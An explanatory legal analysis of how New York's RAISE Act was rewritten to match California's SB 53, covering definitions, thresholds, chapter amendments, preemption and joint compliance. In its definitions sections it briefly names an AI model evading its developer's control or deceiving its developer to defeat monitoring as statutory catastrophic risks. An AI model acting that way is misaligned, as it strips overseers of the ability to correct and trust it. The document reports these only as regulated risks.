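# How New York's RAISE Act was aligned with California's SB 53, and what this does to the patchwork objection

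## The two laws, chapter amendments and the patchwork objection

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are the first two American state laws written specifically for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a rather different bill that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. In her office's announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she described the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

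Industry groups and the Trump administration object that separate state AI laws create a patchwork that companies cannot sensibly work under, and the administration wants one national rule instead. Since the rewrite, New York's law largely matches California's, so the two laws are a useful test of the objection.

### What the two laws require

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including the capabilities that would count as dangerous, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer of any size that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with basic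 facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The report can form part of a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, and large developers must send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The act also protects certain employees who report dangers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text.

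The amended RAISE Act imposes the same three main duties as SB 53. Developers must publish a framework, publish a report with each model, and report serious incidents. The text of the rewrite from the New York State Senate shows that much of the wording is identical. Incident reports are due within 72 hours and go to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services called DIGIT (the statute calls it only "the office"). When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the report to go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York adds a requirement that large developers give DIGIT a statement of their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The act covers only models that companies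 develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

Neither law bans the release of a dangerous model outright, but both require a large developer to follow its own published framework. A developer that promises in its framework to withhold a certain kind of model is therefore legally bound to do so. The attorney general of either state can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation, and in New York the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations.

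### The shared definitions

Both laws define a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further training.

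A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The law counts computing that a developer intends to use as well as computing it has already used, so a company can be covered before its training run passes 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with little revenue of its own therefore qualifies as large if its corporate group exceeds that threshold. Companies that only use or build products on other firms' models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm DWT's guide to the rewrite, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

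Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report.

Most of the duties revolve around catastrophic risk, and the definition has two parts. The first is scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The second part limits the kind of incident. The model must be doing one of these things:

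- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the harm threshold and one of the three behaviours. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the threshold and the behaviours as four alternatives, which makes the definition look far broader than it is. A model that helps one person build a crude weapon does not meet the definition if there is no prospect of mass casualties or enormous damage. Damage that builds up across thousands of unconnected events does not meet it either, however large the total.

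The statutes also exclude from the definition any risk from information a model supplies if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. They exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

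A critical safety incident, which starts the reporting period, is any of four events. The first is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The second and third are loss of control over a frontier model and unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft or alteration, when either causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit does not count.

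### Where the thresholds came from

New York took both numbers from California, whose legislative record explains where they came from better than it explains why they are right. SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same 10^26 threshold together with a training cost above $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, says that SB 53 drew on that bill, the European Union's AI Act and a report by an expert working group that Newsom convened after his veto. The reasoning behind a computing threshold is that AI has progressed mostly by using more resources for training, so the models that take the most computing tend to be the most capable.

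None of this is a reason to choose 10^26 in particular. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25, ten times lower. The working group warned against relying on any single threshold. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticised it for covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 nonetheless kept 10^26 and added a second test, revenue, to decide which developers carry the heavier duties.

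An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the committee lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The committee supports having two classes of developer because better-resourced companies can bear stricter transparency duties, while every frontier developer still meets a basic standard. That explains why there is a revenue test but not why the threshold is $500 million, which looks like the product of bargaining.

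### What a chapter amendment is

Each bill enacted in New York becomes a chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes a chapter the governor has just signed. A governor who dislikes part of a bill can veto it or negotiate changes with the leaders of both houses. If they agree to pass a second bill with those changes, the governor signs the first one as it stands, and the legislature takes up the second in its next session.

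The governor usually records the deal in an approval memorandum, a note explaining why she signed. These memos are optional, according to the New York City Bar Association's glossary, *New York State Legislative Process*. Hochul wrote one for the RAISE Act. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her complaint that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and then her statement that she had agreed on changes with the legislature.

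Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, has a guide called *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) that describes this kind of agreement as a handshake with no legal force. However, the group knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed. The talks are private, and the public sees the exact wording only when legislators introduce the second bill. Until the governor signs that bill, the original text is the law.

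On a plain reading, the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act was in force for about a week, even though everyone had agreed to replace it. The bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December, so it took effect on 19 March 2026, and she did not sign the chapter amendment until 27 March.

Chapter amendments once mostly fixed technical errors. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that by January 2024 Hochul had used them on about one in seven of the bills that reached her, twice her predecessor's rate. Critics complained that a handful of officials were privately remaking bills that 213 legislators had voted on. A sponsor of two amended bills replied that a partial law is better than a veto. The RAISE Act is an extreme case of this practice, since its chapter amendment repeals and replaces the whole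 article that the June 2025 bill created.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also include a clause that bars states from regulating a whole subject. How much state law remains in force depends on what Congress writes.

Ceiling preemption bars states from adding anything to the federal rule. Floor preemption displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. If Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within ten days, a ceiling would make that the deadline everywhere, replacing both New York's 72 hours and California's fifteen days. A floor would replace California's deadline but let New York keep its own.

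SB 53 overrides any rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a California city or county adopted on or after 1 January 2025, so San Francisco and Los Angeles cannot run separate regimes. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The patchwork objection

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede what it calls a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT recounts. Industry groups also speak of a patchwork. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed its alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy and creating clearer expectations for companies operating across state lines".

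The strongest version of the patchwork objection is that a developer trains a frontier model once and offers it to the whole country. A state that regulates how the company tests or releases the model is therefore, in practice, regulating what people in the other 49 states receive. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting "de facto safety rules" for the country's frontier AI companies while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones. People who hold the objection see this as the problem, because voters in Texas or Ohio did not elect the legislators who wrote those rules.

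Differences between state laws also burden companies. Two laws can conflict, and a company then has to follow the stricter one everywhere or keep its model out of a state. For example, the June 2025 RAISE bill would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and SB 53 had no such bar. More often the duties merely overlap. The company can obey both laws, but it has to analyse two sets of definitions, meet two deadlines and answer to two regulators, and a violation of either law can cost it a million dollars or more. Both sets of filings may describe the same model and the same risks, in which case the second set makes nobody safer. Each additional state adds another set, and any state can change its rules at any time, so a company that complies today can't be sure it will still comply next year.

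The last part of the objection is that biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks are matters of national security and so belong to the federal government. Newsom rejected this argument in his 2024 veto message, where he disagreed with people who say that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications.

Anyone who accepts this argument will want ceiling preemption, because floor preemption would leave the differences between states in place. New York could still set a shorter deadline or require an extra filing, and the next state could do the same.

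### Timeline

- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump issues the executive order against state AI laws.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the June 2025 bill, with the agreement to rewrite it.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **6 January 2026:** New York legislators introduce the chapter amendment in the Assembly as A9449, the day before the session opens. The Senate version, S8828, follows two days later.
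- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs S8828.
- **1 January 2027:** The amended RAISE Act takes effect. Cal OES's duty to produce annual reports on critical safety incidents begins the same day.

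## How New York rewrote its law to match California's

### The June 2025 bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, had introduced the New York bill in March and revised it twice in the last ten days before the vote. PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, gives the Senate vote as 58 to 1. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that passed, which carries the suffix B because it was the second revision.

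The bill covered any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant that at least 100 people died or suffered serious injuries, or that the damage came to $1 billion or more. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

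The strongest provision would have stopped a large developer from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition of "deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as public releases, so the ban would have applied to internal use other than training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

The June 2025 bill also covered knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its output so that the smaller model gains similar abilities. Distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch, so a distilled model can be capable and still fall well below 10^26 operations. The bill still counted it as a frontier model if the larger model was one and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

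### Six months of lobbying

The bill did not reach Hochul until 9 December. *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, attributes the delay to a long-standing agreement under which New York's lawmakers hold a bill back until the governor requests it. With a controversial bill, she can wait until the end of the year. In 2023 Hochul waited until 22 December to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, and then vetoed it.

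The delay gave both sides time to lobby the governor. Before the vote, a coalition had argued in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that compulsory testing and audits before release would slow down new models and burden upstart developers most. Over the year, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The group also texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose the bill, Dayen reported in *The American Prospect*.

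Supporters included labour groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation.

Both sides raised campaign money for Hochul. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, held a fundraiser for her, and so did Tech:NYC. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000. Unnamed sources suggested to Dayen that Hochul had left the bill on her desk to get as much as possible from each side, but they were inferring this from the timing. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on the governor's decisions.

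In the week of 8 December, months before the primary, a super PAC called Leading the Future began running advertisements that attacked Bores, a candidate for Congress, over the RAISE Act. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. One person who had seen the governor's draft guessed that the advertisements had frightened her.

Some industry opponents of the bill wanted no state law at all. AI companies and startups were also pressing Hochul to make the bill more like SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A Tech:NYC representative said publicly that her group wanted the bill to be closer to California's law, but Lapowsky's sources recalled the group preferring some of the New York wording in the negotiations. If the sources are right, the governor's first offer gave Tech:NYC more than it had asked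 for.

### The governor's first draft

Hochul sent back her changes on the day the bill reached her, replacing its entire text with a minimally changed version of SB 53. The first reports relied on anonymous sources, but City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gave the same account after the signing.

Her draft removed the bar on deploying dangerous models and the rule on distillation. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million for any violation. It gave developers 15 days to report an incident. It also based coverage on a company's revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, instead of on spending on computing, as the June 2025 bill had. That change matters for young AI companies, which can raise and spend billions before they earn much.

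One source complained to Lapowsky that dropping the distillation rule had "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained models by distillation. The text of the June 2025 bill only partly supports the complaint. Its duties fell on large developers, and a company had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models to count as one. DeepSeek would have escaped the bill if its spending was below that figure, even if it used distillation. The rule would have mattered for a company that had already spent the $100 million and then released a cheaper distilled model, since the protocol, the safeguards and the bar on deployment would have applied to that model too.

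Hochul had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on the bill once it reached her, which gave her until 20 December. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text. The sponsors at first saw her draft as an ultimatum.

### What the sponsors kept

The two sides settled a day before the deadline. SB 53 remained the base text, but Bores and Gounardes got some of their own provisions back. The most visible was the requirement that developers report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it occurred. Both the 72-hour limit and the reasonable-belief trigger came from the June 2025 bill.

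The sponsors also won two changes to the wording of the framework requirement. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. The maximum penalty for repeat violations rose to $3 million, and the law gained a dedicated regulator, DIGIT, which can write rules. The sponsors did not get back the bar on deployment, the distillation rule or the test based on computing costs.

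Hochul recorded the agreement in her approval memorandum. According to Berman and Oberfield, it covers published frameworks with standardised criteria and the 72-hour deadline. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, found that the memorandum also allows the original developer of a model to describe the limits of what it knows about an incident when an unaffiliated company has modified the model. The final statute has no clause about this. It lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but the June 2025 bill already had a similar clause. A developer that wants to rely on the memorandum's provision for modified models may have to ask DIGIT for a rule.

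### The amending bill and the week in March

Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and the Senate passed its version, S8828, on 28 January. The Assembly substituted S8828 for its own A9449 in late February and passed it on 11 March. The bill went to the governor on 20 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and she signed it on 27 March.

That was slightly too late, because the June 2025 text had nominally taken effect on 19 March, the day before S8828 reached her. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, published while the amendment was still in committee, gives the same date. Until she signed the amendment, a large developer releasing a frontier model in New York was on paper subject to the deployment bar and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

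Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report that he did not think anybody in state government was "treating that date as real". He advised developers to keep complying with SB 53 and watch the legislature.

The delay leaves it slightly unclear whether the June 2025 text is in force for the rest of 2026. S8828 immediately changes that text's start date to 1 January 2027 and repeals it on that date. If Hochul had signed before 19 March, the old text would have been repealed at the moment it took effect. She signed after it had taken effect, so the natural reading is that the legislature suspended it on 27 March until its repeal. A litigant could argue that changing the start date of a law that has already started does nothing, so the June 2025 text stays in force until the end of 2026. The legislature obviously did not intend that, and a court would probably reject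 the argument.

### Why New York replaced the text instead of editing it

S8828 replaced the whole article in the June 2025 bill with one built mostly from SB 53's definitions and duties, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

Some June 2025 wording survived, including the restriction to models with a link to New York. The amended RAISE Act still gives private citizens no right to sue and still exempts academic research at the state's universities. The drafters also left out parts of SB 53, including its protections for employees who report dangers.

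Copying was fast, which mattered with a ten-day limit, and California's legislators had already argued over the wording. Copying also makes the two laws easier to follow together. If New York had edited its own bill and kept "critical harm", with its threshold of 100 casualties, a possible attack that would injure 70 people would have counted in California but not in New York. With one shared definition, a developer can do a single analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

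Shared wording may help in court as well. If a California judge decides what it means for a model to "materially contribute" to a disaster, a New York judge may well find that decision persuasive, though it would not be binding.

The disadvantage of copying is that the text was written for a different law. Section 1422(6) of the amended RAISE Act exempts certain documents from New York's freedom of information law, including reports "pursuant to" section 1421 on catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. But section 1421 doesn't require any such reports, and the duty to send them to DIGIT is in section 1422.

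This probably happened when New York adapted SB 53. California put the internal-use reports in the same section as the framework and the transparency report, and its exemption refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its section on reporting but did not update the reference. Read literally, New York's exemption does not cover the reports it was meant to protect. A court would probably correct the mistake, and DIGIT must restrict access to the reports in any case, but a company describing the risks of an unreleased model would rather not depend on a court for this protection.

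The act also has a mistake in a section that New York wrote itself rather than copied. That section penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but the act never defines that term.

By copying California's law, New York also adopted the California legislature's compromises. The $500 million revenue threshold came out of bargaining in Sacramento, and New York adopted it without a comparable public debate. Dayen notes that OpenAI and other large technology companies had helped weaken the California bill before it passed. New York's sponsors took no part in those negotiations but had to start from the result.

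### The three texts compared

| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53, for models with a link to New York; academic research exempt |
| **Distilled models** | Count as frontier models if distilled from one at a computing cost above $5 million | No special rule; must pass 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
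| **Harm threshold** | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| **Bar on deploying models that pose unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | No |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | No |
| **Incident definition** | Critical harm, or events such as theft of weights or failure of controls that give demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Four events, three of which require actual harm; the fourth is a model deceiving its developer | Same as SB 53 |
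| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Regulator** | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Cal OES receives reports; attorney general sues | DIGIT receives reports and writes rules; attorney general sues |

The audit row contradicts several published summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT) listed an annual independent audit among the duties in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says that the March rewrite dropped an audit requirement and a section protecting whistleblowers, but the text that passed in June has neither.

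These firms probably worked from an earlier version of the bill. The coalition letter published by the R Street Institute places an annual audit in section 1421(4), but in the final version that section covers incident reports. Cooley also describes a $5 million test for large developers that does not appear in the final definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), written a month after the vote, lists the duties without an audit and matches the final text. The legislature had not passed an audit requirement, so the sponsors did not lose one in December. A later bill from the New York State Legislature, A11636, would have large frontier developers bring in a third-party verifier, so audits may still return.

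### Whether the result is stronger than SB 53

After the signing, Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Bores said that they had moved the bill beyond SB 53 and shown that California's law was not a ceiling. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, lists the improvements, chiefly the faster reports, the higher penalty for repeat violations, the more detailed frameworks and the new office. It also claims wider access to incident reports, but the act gives that access only to other government bodies, not to the public.

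Most of the claim is fair when the law is compared with SB 53, except that New York has no whistleblower protections of its own for AI developers' staff. But some of the gains are small. Atleson doubted that the words "in detail" would change what companies write. The words could matter in a lawsuit, because the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, and it is hard to prove that a developer broke a vague promise.

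New York gave up a great deal compared with the June 2025 bill. That bill would have let the state argue in court that a risk was unreasonable even if the company's own policy allowed it. It would also have let the attorney general seek a court order that could stop a release, while the penalties clause in the new text provides only for monetary penalties.

Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked specificity has some merit. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, so a company could not be sure before a release how the attorney general would judge it. But courts routinely apply reasonableness standards, as in negligence cases, and the uncertainty might have made companies more careful. Hochul could also have kept the prohibition and asked for a clearer test.

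The incident rules involve a similar trade-off. Michael Borgia, a partner at DWT, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the June 2025 wording could have made even a tiny increase in risk reportable. The new definition is clearer, but it leaves out some alarming events. The June 2025 bill would have required a report if thieves copied a frontier model's weights, even before anyone was hurt, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Under the amended RAISE Act, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident.

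Some changes made the law stronger. The casualty threshold fell by about half, and evading human control became one of the listed dangers. Large developers must now tell the state about risks from models they use internally. Developers that have spent too little to fall under the June 2025 bill must now publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, although the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers.

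A harsher criticism is that the rewrite was pointless. Lapowsky observed that frontier developers already had to meet these requirements in California, so repeating them in New York would mainly let a second attorney general punish violations. One of her sources saw little difference between signing the governor's draft and vetoing the bill. That was a reasonable view of the first draft. The biggest difference between that draft and the final law is DIGIT's power to make rules. DWT points out that SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable authority. DIGIT can add reporting and publication requirements that neither legislature wrote, and it is part of a department that Borgia considers one of the country's most aggressive technology regulators.

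## Meeting both laws with one compliance programme, and what each state requires separately

New York copied so much of SB 53 that a developer can do most of the compliance work for both states once. Cooley calls a harmonised approach "feasible", and the text of both statutes supports this for the documents that developers must publish. A large developer must also register with New York, pay a fee there, and follow whistleblower rules that exist only in California.

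### Checking whether the laws cover a company

Suppose a company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, then uses another 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Both laws add the two figures. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold of 10^26, so the model is a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer. If the company had planned and carried out only the initial training, neither law would have covered it.

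The company had revenue of $480 million in the preceding calendar year, and another business with the same owner had $40 million. Both laws count affiliates' revenue, so the total is $520 million. This is above the $500 million threshold, so the company is a large frontier developer in both California and New York.

The developer in this example has the heavier duties only because its affiliate's $40 million in revenue is added to its own. Under both statutes, an affiliate is a business that controls the developer, is under its control or has the same controlling owner. Neither statute defines control. If the developer held only a small stake in the other business, that revenue probably wouldn't count, and the developer would stay at $480 million with the lighter duties. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates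 could include major investors, which is true under the statute's wording only if the investor has control. A fund that owns 8% of a developer would not normally qualify, however much revenue it has.

Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a developer can move between the two classes every January. A company whose 2026 revenue passes $500 million in December will be a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. Neither statute gives the company a grace period to write its framework, so it needs to start before its revenue passes the threshold.

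It is harder to tell who counts as a frontier developer when a company modifies someone else's model. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether this brings them within the law. If one company trains and releases a model using 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and a second company adds 0.3 × 10^26, the finished model passes the 10^26 threshold. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company did so itself, so on one reading the frontier model has no frontier developer. A regulator could reply that the second company trained a frontier model, and that the statute counts the original training run toward the total no matter who carried it out. The wording allows either reading. New York copied the definition, so companies at least face the same uncertainty in both states.

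New York's law also requires the model to have a link to the state. A company that offers a chatbot nationwide easily meets this condition. A company that uses a new model only in its California offices may not, in which case it would have no duties in New York for that model until the model's release. The statute also covers a model that a company trains or runs in New York without releasing it, although DWT describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available there.

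SB 53 has no such limit. Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to companies outside California, while Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state. The question would mainly matter to a developer that is based elsewhere and keeps its model out of California.

New York's law exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and academic research at the state's universities. SB 53 has neither exemption. A New York university that trained a frontier model and released it nationally might therefore have to publish a transparency report for California but not for New York. A Massachusetts university releasing the same model would not be exempt in either state.

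### One framework for two states

Both states require a large frontier developer to cover the same ten topics in its framework. The table lists these topics beside OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published the framework on 28 May 2026, two months after Hochul signed New York's rewrite, and wrote it to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The May version does not mention New York.

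| Topic required by both statutes | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Use of national, international and industry standards | Names ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and the US government's NIST risk framework as influences; lists several security standards |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control |
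| Safeguards based on the results of risk assessments | Lists monitoring, automated classifiers and human review, without matching particular safeguards to particular tiers |
| Review of risks before a release or extensive internal use | A written justification for accepting the remaining risk, drawing on recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Use of outside assessors | The company "may" seek input from independent evaluators |
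| Updates to the framework, and how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report | Yearly assessment and a public changelog; no test for when a modification is substantial under SB 53 |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, access controls, staff screening and penetration testing, among others |
| Response to critical safety incidents | Steps from detection to external reporting |
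| Internal governance | Names the legal entity responsible for SB 53 and refers readers to a separate policy for more on deployment decisions |
| Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Applies to internal models "in some cases" |

New York changed California's "approaches" to "handles" and added "in detail". In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect, though "handles" could suggest slightly more attention to what the company does. The addition of "in detail" is the more important difference, but her chart omits it.

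OpenAI's passage on outside experts is a good test of those words. It is one short paragraph, mainly saying that the company may ask evaluators and other experts for input. That describes an approach, which is to treat outside evaluation as optional and decide case by case. But it would be hard to call it a detailed account, which would presumably explain when the company brings evaluators in, what access they get and what happens if they find a problem. The treatment of internal use has the same weakness, because the framework does not identify when it applies to internal models. The section on protecting model weights, however, would probably pass in either state.

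The attorney general of either state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework. In New York, a framework that is too vague could itself be a violation, even if the developer does everything it promised. That would be harder to argue in California if the framework says something substantive about all ten topics. No court has ruled on how much detail is enough, and a New York judge could still decide that the extra words in the state's law add very little.

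Detail is also a risk for the developer, since each specific promise is another one it can break. If a developer adds specifics to satisfy New York and publishes a single document, California's attorney general can enforce those specifics too. The developer could avoid this by publishing a separate, vaguer framework for California, but anyone could compare the two, and a discrepancy might lead to claims that one is misleading. Most developers will probably prefer one document that meets New York's standard, in which case New York's wording will affect what they promise in California.

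Companies can limit their exposure by keeping their legal framework apart from their voluntary safety policy. The penalty for breaking a framework does not obviously apply to a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary.

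The split between legal frameworks and voluntary policies also affects how companies can revise them. A company that makes a material change to its legal framework must publish a justification, but neither law requires one for a change to a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic reverse a change in version 3.0 of the RSP. A company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could still break the rule against misleading statements.

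Even a promise in the legal framework can leave the company wide discretion. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and makes a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. To prove a breach, an attorney general would probably need evidence that OpenAI had released a model against its own conclusions or had skipped the assessment.

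### Whether the existing frameworks cover New York

Safety policies of this kind are older than the laws that require them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published the plan on 19 December, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Anthropic's announcement does not mention New York, though the phrase "other regulatory requirements" could cover that state's rules.

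New York's act does not require a framework to name the state or to be a separate document, so a framework written for SB 53 can serve in New York if its content meets the act's requirements. OpenAI's framework does not mention New York, but I would not treat that as a gap in itself, because the framework at least touches on all ten topics and the act has not yet taken effect. The framework probably gives too little detail on outside evaluators, internal use and substantial modification, and OpenAI would be wise to expand those passages before January. When it announced the framework, OpenAI (2026) promised to update it as regulatory requirements develop.

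Other companies may have similar work to do. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Neither state requires numerical thresholds or audits, so a framework without them can still comply. Unclear decision authority is more of a legal problem, because internal governance is one of the ten topics and is hard to describe in detail without saying who decides.

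### Updates, transparency reports and public statements

Both states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. One review and one published justification can satisfy both laws. A company that adds detail for New York should check whether the addition is a material change, because SB 53 is already in force and its 30-day deadline would then apply.

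The transparency report is even easier to share between the states. It is due by the time the developer deploys the model, and it has to include:

- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

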